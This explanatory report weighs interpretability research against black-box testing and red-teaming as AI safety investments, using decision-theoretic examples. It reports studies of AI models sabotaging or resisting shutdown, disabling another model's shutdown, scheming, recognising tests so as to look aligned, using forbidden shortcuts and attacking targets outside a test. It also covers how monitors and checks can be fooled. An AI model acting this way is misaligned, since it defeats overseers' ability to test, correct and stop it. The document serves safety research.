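# The case for interpretability research and its rank among AI safety investments

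## What is being compared, and what are the claims?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It dates back at least to the 1980s, when researchers began to examine what small neural networks had learned. Most recent work studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will make AI safer. Others pursue the same goal by giving a model inputs and judging it by its outputs, without studying its internals. Both approaches need money, computing time and skilled researchers, so anyone who wants to reduce the risks from AI has to decide how to divide these resources between them.

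When a newly trained model has passed every safety test its developer has, the developer must decide whether to release it and whether examining it further is worth the expense.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A programmer can read an ordinary program before releasing it. If payroll software pays overtime at the wrong rate, a programmer can find the line of code that sets the rate. A neural network also runs on code, but that code only describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The network's behaviour comes from those numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the network, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to shrink the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*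 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, says that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns.

The developer has a complete copy of its model but still cannot look up why the model passed. Anyone who holds the weights can read or alter every internal number, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the numbers are hard to interpret. As the model processes text, each layer computes a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or fragment of a word. Trying to give each number a meaning mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The test results don't explain why the model passed either. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

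### Tools that look inside

A white-box method reads or changes a model's weights or activations. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that takes in activations and scores them for one property. For example, a developer might suspect evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises when it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. The developer collects prompts from tests and from ordinary use, records the activations *h* at one layer for each, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for test prompts and low for the rest. A high score on a new prompt then suggests that the activations contain information that the prompt is a test, but it may instead reflect a surface difference between the two sets of prompts. Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it answers.

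Steering goes after that last question. It takes in a prompt and a direction in the space of activations, and it gives out the model's answer after someone has added the direction to the activations or subtracted it. Barez and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a medical chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital after a fainting spell and backs down when the patient objects. The researcher writes *k* pairs of texts, one of each pair showing the wanted behaviour (standing by an assessment) and the other the unwanted one (giving in), and records the activations at the last position of each text. The steering vector is the average difference:

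*v* = (1/*k*) · Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

While the model writes its answer, the researcher replaces *h* with *h + αv* at every step, where *α* sets the strength.

Something close to the release example has happened. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (2025), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. That figure needs some caution because, as the DeepMind team notes, the core difficulty with this kind of experiment is showing that the changed behaviour was already there and is not a side effect of tampering with the activations.

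Probes and steering both need someone to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It takes in an activation vector and gives out a short list of active "features" from a very large dictionary, so that

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* says how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers train it on two demands at once: rebuild the original activations, and use few features to do it. A language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that opens files". The developer could scan the features that were active during the safety tests and look for anything odd. But the rebuilding is imperfect, and a feature with a sensible label may play no part in producing the answer.

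Circuit analysis starts with one specific behaviour, usually the next word after a given prompt, and maps the internal parts that produce it and the connections between them as a graph. Researchers test the graph by interfering with the model. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on two different prompts, copy one part's activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Of the four tools, circuit analysis gives the most detailed explanation and requires the most resources. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain a single token (one word or word fragment), while the behaviour that worries a developer may unfold over a long stretch of text. They call work "mechanistic" only if it both examines the internals and tests cause and effect, so a probe alone doesn't qualify, though it does count as interpretability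 under the broader definition used here.

### Tools that work from outside

Black-box testing means judging a model from its inputs and outputs. In the simplest form, scripted testing, the developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, scores the outputs by a set rule, and reports the pass rate. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that produce a chosen kind of bad behaviour, then report the successful attacks or say that they found none.

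An automated auditing agent does much of this hunting on its own, producing scored transcripts from a short instruction. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic published in 2025, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario, converses with the model under test, and simulates the results of any tools that model tries to use. Another model (the judge) grades the transcript. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a set-up for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The auditor is instructed to make one clearly harmful request in a disguise it invents, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The judge scores the worst moment in the conversation, giving 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help.

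Because invented scenarios can look artificial, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor continues from the transcript of a real coding session. Automated agents have also been used in release decisions. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes an auditing system for coding agents, notes that Anthropic used auditing agents when testing Claude Opus 4 before deployment. An auditing agent is a black-box tool only if it works solely through conversation. If the developer also gives it a probe or a sparse autoencoder, interpretability deserves part of the credit for any success.

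The remaining tool is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A person or a monitoring model reads that text and may judge, for instance, that the model was planning to cheat. This counts as black-box testing here because it requires no access to the model's internals. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) likewise classifies language-model monitors as black-box and probes as white-box.

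Other authors define these categories differently. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) excludes any view of intermediate computations from black-box access, and allows that chain of thought may come from access to internal traces. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists activation monitoring as a white-box variant of chain-of-thought monitoring. Some authors add a grey-box category but disagree on what it includes. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) say that grey-box access can include some of the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes logs and records of an agent's actions but none of the model's internals.

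The word "interpretability" is sometimes applied even to methods that this report defines as black-box. For example, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic interpretability" for a conversation in which a model helps a person to understand it.

The labels matter when someone adds up results, because whatever the chain of thought catches is credited to the side it is assigned to. A more substantive reason to keep the chain of thought separate from the internals comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguishes whether a reasoning text reflects the internal computation from whether a monitor can detect the behaviour of interest, and its two case studies had opposite results. In one, on security flaws,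 probes and interventions found the relevant information inside the models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer. In the other, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact cause.

### General understanding and particular jobs

Fundamental interpretability research aims at a general understanding of how trained networks compute, without a particular product or test in mind. Applied research starts from a task, as when a developer pays for a probe that detects evaluation awareness in a model it wants to release. A university group that asks why networks store several concepts in one neuron is doing fundamental research, which may or may not lead to a better probe some years later. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides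 the subject similarly, separating methods and foundations from applications.

The border between fundamental and applied work is blurry, because the same sparse autoencoder can serve both purposes. The distinction is also similar to a dispute within the field between ambitious researchers, who want to reverse-engineer networks fully or nearly so, and pragmatic ones, who want the simplest method that makes measurable progress on a safety problem. But evidence for applied work does not automatically support fundamental work. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 used a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the DeepMind team describe its key result as an application that rested on a very incomplete understanding of the model. Anyone who cites this case as evidence for fundamental research has to show that earlier fundamental research made it possible.

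### Worth funding, necessary, or first in line

People who argue for interpretability often switch between claiming that the research is worth some investment, that it is necessary for a stated safety goal, and that it is the top priority. These claims require different kinds of evidence.

The claim that interpretability research is "worth some investment" requires the least support. It needs one believable route from the research to a better decision, with a benefit larger than the cost. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 possible routes in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), including auditing a finished model before release. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports the same idea from Olah, one of the founders of the field, who called it a mulligan, a golf term for a second try at a bad shot. When a small discussion group scored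 Nanda's list, auditing a finished model came third but was also the most disputed of the highly rated entries. A list of possible routes is weak evidence that any of them will work, but the claim requires only one that works well enough.

Some invented numbers illustrate what "well enough" means. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model has a harmful tendency its tests missed. A white-box audit would catch half of such cases and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. If the developer acts on what the audit finds, the chance of releasing a harmful model falls from 4% to 2%. The audit is worth buying if that reduction is worth more than its price, and this calculation doesn't depend on whether other methods exist.

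Whether a method is necessary depends on the alternatives. A method is necessary if a stated safety goal cannot be reached without it, so anyone who claims this has to show that every alternative fails, including combinations of alternatives and methods that nobody has tried yet. Examples of the method succeeding cannot show this. If an audit meets a developer's goal of getting the risk down to 2% by catching half of the hidden cases, but a longer round of red-teaming would catch half of them too, then the audit was useful but unnecessary.

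The goal needs careful wording. Barez and colleagues list the purposes for which they think mechanistic methods are most needed, including finding intentions that do not show in the outputs, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Whether these purposes require mechanistic methods is open to argument. But the list also includes understanding the internal mechanism of a behaviour, which requires studying internals by definition. That does not establish whether a developer needs such an understanding to release a model safely. Barez and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, asking whether anyone would still need the mechanism if some other method could guarantee safety. They say the safety community has not agreed on whether better training will eventually remove the need.

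Calling interpretability the "top priority" means claiming that the next unit of money or labour would reduce risk more there than anywhere else. Testing that claim requires estimating the marginal value of interpretability and of each rival use of the same money. Marginal value is the extra benefit from one more unit, given what is already being spent. In the earlier illustration, suppose the money for the white-box audit could instead buy a better automated auditing agent, which catches three quarters of the hidden cases and so cuts the risk from 4% to 1%. The agent is then the better first purchase, although the audit is still worth buying. The order can change once the developer has the agent. If the audit catches half of what the agent misses, it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and it might then be a better purchase than a second agent that repeats the first one's mistakes.

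Very little published work gives such numbers. Barez and colleagues urge investors to estimate the marginal safety improvement before they put large sums into mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind team argues that the next interpretability researcher should take a pragmatic rather than an ambitious approach. That argument doesn't address whether the developer should hire that researcher or another red-teamer, which would require evidence about both.

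## Which arguments for interpretability need only weak assumptions about machine learning?

In 2020, Daniel Filan, then a PhD student working on the transparency of neural networks, argued for investing in interpretability. He chose premises that people with very different views of AI safety could accept. He wanted developers to be able to examine whatever system they had built, before releasing it, and work out whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Many safety researchers start with a blueprint for a safe system, but Filan said he had none and did not favour anyone else's.

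### Filan's premises

Filan concedes that his case relies on powerful AI systems being large learned networks, roughly like those of 2020. If developers wrote powerful systems by hand instead, tools for reading weights would be of little use. The assumption looks safe so far, since the most capable systems of 2026 still fit that description.

He also assumes that training does not guarantee good behaviour in deployment. On AXRP (2023), a podcast that Filan hosts, the alignment researcher Mark Xu said that if a system has killed nobody in training, that is some reason to think it will kill nobody later, but no guarantee that it will act the same way in unfamiliar situations.

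This is hard to dispute as a description of ordinary training. Rohin Shah, who had published the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* since 2018, wrote the longest reply to Filan and accepted the premise for training "by default". But he thought better training might provide a strong enough argument for safety, even without a proof. In adversarial training, for example, a second system searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developer trains the model on those failures. If a capable enough searcher can no longer find failures, the model probably has none left within the range searched. Filan answered that such a searcher would need a good view of the model's internals. If he is wrong, developers might get their assurance from training, and the case for a separate internal check becomes much weaker.

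The next premise is that developers cannot simulate every real situation in advance. Some situations are too complicated, such as everything that the chief executive of Amazon might face, which is Filan's example. Others depend on the finished system, because people will adapt to it, learn from its predictions or try to exploit it. Filan also gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Nobody knew the primes in 2020, although a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly. A model could behave well until it sees the right pair and badly from then on. Testers can show a model a fake news story to see how it reacts, but they could not trigger this change with a fake pair of primes, because the model could check it.

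Developers almost certainly can't simulate every situation a model will face. But this matters only if the model might behave very differently in the situations they missed. Companies test most products on a small sample of possible uses before selling them, and that usually works. Another objection is that developers will scale up gradually and fix problems as they appear. Filan replied that somebody will always be the first to use a system of a given power in a given domain, and that new problems might appear suddenly. This reply is more convincing if dangerous behaviour increases abruptly with capability, but that is a bigger assumption than any above.

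Finally, Filan assumes that if developers can easily check whether a system would be disastrous, they will do so and won't release a system that fails the check, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. He sets aside groups that behave badly on purpose and most harms that come from several systems interacting. The assumption is plausible when the check gives a clear warning of extinction, but less so when the warning is ambiguous and the company is racing its rivals. If developers would release the system anyway, the research produces knowledge that nobody acts on.

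These premises explain why a developer would want a way to look inside its model, but they don't show that researchers can build one. Filan called it an open question whether neural networks can be made transparent, and he allowed that extracting some of the needed information might take an impractical amount of computing. Developers would also need to know what to look for. Filan wanted definitions of words like "agent" and "belief" that refer to a network's structure, so that developers could apply them before running the network. Defining an agent as a system whose behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming that it has a goal doesn't help, because applying that definition requires watching the system behave. He admitted that "belief" and "optimisation" had long been hard to define satisfactorily in structural terms.

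### Why look inside instead of testing for longer?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. Both also apply to more limited methods.

The first is that internal evidence can separate hypotheses when behaviour can't. Suppose a developer wonders whether its model is honest or scheming, meaning that it behaves well for now while it pursues a hidden aim. After a test, the developer should update as follows:

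odds of scheming after a pass = odds before × P(pass | scheming) / P(pass | honest)

If a scheming model would pass every test that an honest one would, passing tests doesn't change the odds that a model is scheming, however many it passes. But suppose an internal check raises an alarm for 60% of scheming models and 5% of honest ones (invented figures). If the check raises no alarm for a model, the odds that it is scheming are multiplied by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so they fall by more than half. Gao compares this to debugging. A programmer who prints a few values at a time learns little from each run and can easily be misled, while one who uses a proper debugger often notices several wrong assumptions at once.

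Part of this argument needs almost no assumptions about machine learning. A model's weights and its input together determine the probabilities of its outputs. So if two models would act differently on the same future input, their weights must already differ, even if they have given identical answers to every test. The argument also needs the stronger assumption that somebody can find the difference and recognise what it means.

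Gao's second reason is that a developer who knows why a fix works can better predict when it will stop working. Suppose a model deceives users, the developer trains it not to, and the deception disappears from the tests. The training may have removed the tendency or taught the model to recognise tests. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why a developer should take the second possibility seriously. Gao compares a developer who can't tell which has happened to somebody who repairs software by toggling settings until it runs, without knowing what will break it again.

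This requires more than the first reason does, because the explanation has to be correct and stay informative as the model changes. A developer who learns that a fix depends on one internal signal can check that signal after the next round of training. If the new model does the same job another way, the old explanation might at best be a reason to test the fix again.

### The value of free evidence

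Filan and Gao both treat interpretability as a source of evidence, and a general theorem describes when evidence is worth having. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of it in 1967. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already found a similar result in an unpublished note, as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper and L. J. Savage in a 1954 book.

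Good considers someone who has to choose one of several actions and doesn't know which of several hypotheses is true. Let *u*ᵢⱼ be the value of action *j* if hypothesis *H*ᵢ is true. Someone who acts immediately picks the action with the highest expected value:

*V*(act now) = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) · *u*ᵢⱼ

Now suppose that a free experiment has possible results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. The decision-maker can wait for the result, update, and then pick the best action given that result. Weighting each result by its probability gives

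*V*(look first) = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) · P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) · *u*ᵢⱼ

The value of acting now can be split up by result in the same way, except that the choice of action comes before the sum:

*V*(act now) = maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) · P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) · *u*ᵢⱼ

Looking at free evidence before acting never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off in expectation, because they can still choose the action they would have chosen without it. It makes them better off in expectation unless a single action would be best whatever the result.

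The release decision shows how much this condition matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, releasing a safe one brings 5 units of benefit, and withholding the model has a value of 0. Releasing the model without further investigation has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the developer should withhold it.

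Now give the developer a free white-box check that raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models and catches a share *d* of dangerous ones. If the developer releases the model only when there is no alarm, the expected value is

0.9 × 0.95 × 5 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 100 = 4.275 − 10(1 − *d*)

| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance that a model is dangerous after no alarm | Value of releasing when there is no alarm | Best decision after no alarm | Worth of the check |
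|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | −0.725 | Withhold | 0 |
| 60% | 4.5% | 0.275 | Release | 0.275 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 3.275 | Release | 3.275 |

When a model passes the check that catches half of the dangerous models, its estimated risk falls from 10% to 5.5%. But releasing the model makes sense only below about 4.8%, so the developer withholds it whatever the result, and the check has no value. The check starts to have value once it catches more than 57.25% of dangerous models. Improving it from 30% to 55% would not change this developer's decision.

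The value of a check depends just as much on the developer's starting estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. Without a check, it would release the model, for an expected value of 2.9. The check that catches half of dangerous models raises this by 0.755, to 3.655, because the developer would hold the model back after an alarm. The same check is worth nothing to the more worried developer. It is also worthless if the starting estimate is below about 0.5%, because the developer would dismiss any alarm as probably false.

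People disagree widely about this starting estimate. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. The value of interpretability depends on which decisions the evidence could change, so it doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the estimate.

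Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as it is usually stated and examines what its proof assumes. Three of these assumptions matter most for a developer. Gathering the evidence must be free and have no other downside. Making the observation must not affect the facts that determine whether the action succeeds. The developer must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and act on them.

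The evidence can be inconclusive. Good's proof covers an alarm with known error rates, because the developer knows for certain whether the alarm went off. When a researcher studies some ambiguous features and becomes 70% confident that they represent deception, no definite observation corresponds to that 70%, so the proof does not directly apply, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to such uncertain evidence.

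### Does understanding become unaffordable?

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence takes no resources, but interpretability research takes a lot. This was Shah's main objection to Filan. He expected a network's mechanism to become harder to understand at least in proportion to the network's size, and probably faster. In the best case, the network would divide into neat modules that people could study separately, but he doubted that people would easily recognise them.

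Shah supported this with a rough estimate. Training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps 10 person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah thought that including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten. Filan added that the first attempt was bound to be unusually expensive, since those researchers were also learning what to look for.

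Filan also pointed out that larger networks cost more to train. From published scaling laws for language models, he derived a tentative rule that training cost rises with the number of parameters to the power of 1.6. If this rule is applied to Shah's estimate and the cost of understanding rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a network a thousand times larger costs about 800 times as much to understand as to train, down from 50,000. If the cost of understanding rises with the square of the number of parameters, the ratio is about 800,000. Shah accepted the rule as a reasonable estimate but doubted that understanding would scale so favourably, and neither of them had data on this.

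They also had different procedures in mind. Shah imagined developers training a huge network all at once and then having to decipher it, like engineers trying to explain a laptop without knowing how it was built. Someone in the discussion suggested that developers could instead build up their understanding module by module, as the computer industry did with laptops. Shah agreed that this might work but thought that developers who did this would fall behind competitors who trained everything at once.

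*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives another answer to the cost objection: neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, while biologists study organisms that nobody designed and don't seem discouraged. This is a good reason to start, but biologists have been working for centuries without a deadline, whereas interpretability researchers have to finish before a model is released.

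Automation could change these estimates considerably, since language models already do some of the labelling that people once did by hand. But Filan wanted the checking method to rest on a trusted algorithm, and to use a learned system only if someone had already made that system transparent and verified it. If an opaque model produced the explanations, the developer would have to check that model too.

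Even if understanding networks becomes easier, complete understanding may be out of reach. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that answering even one question about a network with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because networks sometimes compensate when researchers disable a part.

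I think Shah's objection succeeds against the most ambitious version of Filan's story, in which developers understand a powerful system thoroughly, discover that it is dangerous and decide not to release it. Shah found other routes to safety more plausible, including laws, greater caution among researchers and sets of safety tests. But he also said that the research was useful and that he wanted more people to do it. For example, a law that requires transparency would be easier to pass if transparency were cheaper, and a demonstration that a small model is deceptive would be more convincing if researchers could show the mechanism. Filan responded that small improvements won't make such a law attractive if transparency stays extremely expensive, which is the same threshold problem as in the release example.

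### Will the findings apply to future systems?

Researchers can only study networks that exist, and the most dangerous systems may work differently. Olah, whose team studied image classifiers, has often heard this objection from people who think his methods would fail on models that plan, have memory, are very large or use language. He called the concern reasonable, but noted that in 2013 many people thought image classifiers were impossible to understand. He added that critics who keep moving on to a harder kind of model risk underrating the progress so far.

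The field has since moved from image classifiers to language models. General ideas, such as looking for features and the circuits that connect them, still apply, but a detailed account of how one classifier recognises dogs is of little help with a chatbot. This gives fundamental research some advantage over findings about a single model. Gao also wants knowledge that applies beyond current models, because he expects advanced AI to look very different from them. But he has to assume that such knowledge exists and that people can find it by studying today's networks, which goes beyond Filan's premises.

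### Could the research speed up dangerous AI?

The interpretability work that produces evidence could also bring dangerous systems closer. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised this concern even though he considers interpretability some of the best research available. He guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI models, but he expects that if it ever succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will produce serious capability gains first. He would like researchers to share those findings only with people who have promised not to use them to advance the frontier. He admits that secrecy slows research and would make it harder for the field to grow.

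Potts provides evidence for this worry while defending interpretability against a different complaint, that it never improves anything. He notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing networks to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, which led to better versions of a rival model design. If interpretability deserves credit for these successes, then it can speed up capabilities.

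Olah's reply, which Hubinger reported in 2019, is that any harm from faster progress would come with a benefit. If developers can build better models by understanding them than by trial and error, progress speeds up, but developers also understand more of what they build. If trial and error keeps working better, interpretability speeds up progress very little and still helps with audits. Olah thought trial and error was working much better. His team had found a cluster of neurons that detected three-dimensional curvature and concluded that adding neurons there might help. Meanwhile, someone else got much better results by adding many layers and trying a dozen other changes.

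That was a fair description of the field in 2019, but it is weak evidence about a more successful field. Olah had also asked respected machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted practical steps for improving their models. So outside interest may be greatest just when Soares's worry becomes serious.

Good's theorem can't settle this dispute because it concerns a single decision-maker. A published finding is available to every developer, including those who will use it to build stronger models and never run the safety check. In the release example, suppose that publishing the research causes expected harm of 1. The check that catches 90% of dangerous models then has a net value of 2.275, but the one that catches 60% has a net value of −0.725. Narrow tools, such as a probe for evaluation awareness, probably carry less of this risk than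 a general theory of how networks learn.

### What if the tool is wrong?

A developer who trusts a bad check can end up worse off than one with no check. Suppose the developer in the example believes its check catches 90% of dangerous models, but it catches only 30%. The developer releases the model if the check raises no alarm and expects to gain 3.275, but the true expected value is 4.275 − 7 = −2.725. Without the check, the developer would have withheld the model and lost nothing.

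This doesn't contradict Good, who measures the value of evidence by the decision-maker's own probabilities, and by those the overconfident developer did well. A developer that is unsure how well its check works can avoid the problem by taking that doubt into account. If it thinks the check is equally likely to catch 90% or 30% of dangerous models, it should treat the check as one that catches 60%, which is worth 0.275. So developers need to measure how often their tools fail, and a tool with a known, mediocre error rate may be more useful than an impressive one that nobody has tested.

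Measuring the error rate once may not be enough. If a developer trains its model until the alarm stops, the model may learn to hide the signal but keep the dangerous tendency. The check then changes what it is supposed to detect, which breaks one of the conditions of Good's proof. Commenters on Gao's essay saw this as a limit on many practical safety methods. One suggested that developers could slow the problem by using the signal to choose between approaches instead of training against it, and hoped that deeper understanding would be harder to fool.

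### How much investment does this justify?

Funding research buys only a chance of a better check. Suppose a research programme has a 10% chance of improving the developer's check from 50% to 90%, and otherwise achieves nothing. For each release decision like the one above, the programme is worth 0.3275 before costs. If the chance of success is 0.1%, it is worth about 0.003. Filan's premises are compatible with either chance of success, and with many release decisions or only a few.

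Weak assumptions therefore support some spending on interpretability, as long as the research has a realistic chance of producing a check that could change a decision and costs less than that chance is worth. They don't determine how much to spend. Potts gives no figures either, but says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely mainly on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

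## Can black-box testing and red-teaming do the job alone?

Potts would, with good reason, rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing for now. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it. Testers need no theory of how the network works, so they can use the same test on this year's model and next year's. Testing also measures the model's behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about.

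Once a test exists, running it another thousand times takes only computing time. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that soaring computing costs and the pace of development were putting pressure on the people who evaluate the most advanced models.

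These tests find real failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model released in September, describes a test with very hard hacking problems and a forbidden shortcut to the answer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another test, when the models met a barrier such as an access error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

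Testers can often find the cause too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Much of the problem therefore came from ambiguity in the instructions.

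### Why models resisted shutdown

The best example of a black-box explanation concerns a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade's paper, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

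Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a search for a simpler explanation of a model's behavior than self-preservation. The company's interpretability team did the work, but they used black-box tools, reading the model's reasoning and rewriting its instructions.

The team told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep calling a command that gave it maths problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. On the third call, the model learned that the next call would shut it down before it could submit them. The team counted anything except immediately making the next call as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to save its work. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. By the stricter measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs.

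When the team then warned the model at the start that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's reasoning always included a need to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. Gemini didn't seem to have a clear priority between two instructions. So the team wrote a prompt that put shutdown above every other instruction. The prompt also told the model to keep calling the command, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Compliance reached 100% over 1,000 runs.

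Compliance stayed at 100% when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same prompts stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting shutdown. Finally, the team restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

The team drew a hypothesis from the reasoning text and tested it with new prompts and changed timing. The tests were important because a model's stated reasons may be false. Even if Gemini's reasons were false, its resistance disappeared when the conflict was removed.

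The explanation has limits. The team didn't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they thought there could still be a mild preference for self-preservation that this environment was too noisy to measure. Palisade's own clearer prompts mostly reduced resistance without ending it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance even rose, from 93% to 97%. Palisade's prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind's team tried them in their own environment.

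A commenter on the DeepMind post read the same data differently, arguing that the model recognises that staying on helps it finish its task, but that an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning. Developers can forbid shutdown resistance in a prompt, but they can't list every harmful action that might help with some task. Another commenter replied that wanting to finish a particular task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the latter. The first commenter answered that the narrow reasoning was what worried him, because it applies to so many tasks. They agreed on how the models behaved but disagreed about what this predicts in other situations.

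Later results suggest caution about such predictions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the model's goal. It also describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who say their prompts never stressed a goal. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model that it had previously worked well with.

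### What a clean record shows

DeepMind's team also accepted that more runs might turn up an occasional failure despite the clarified prompt. A short calculation shows how often failures could occur after a perfect record. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

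(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. 3,000 clean tests may be enough for a minor fault, such as a rude answer, but no realistic number of tests would be enough for a failure that would be unacceptable even once.

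The tests must also be independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, it has 3,000 results but has sampled only 30 situations. Even if all 3,000 results are clean, the model might fail in nearly 10% of situations of that kind. Likewise, DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs give strong evidence about the one prompt they tested but little about others.

The grader also has to detect failures. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*), so missing half of them doubles it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff with Astra, and its monitor found no cases of the most severe category of misbehaviour, in which an action forms part of a broader misaligned plan. That would put the rate below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor were perfect, but only below about 1 in 1,800 if it catches a tenth of such cases.

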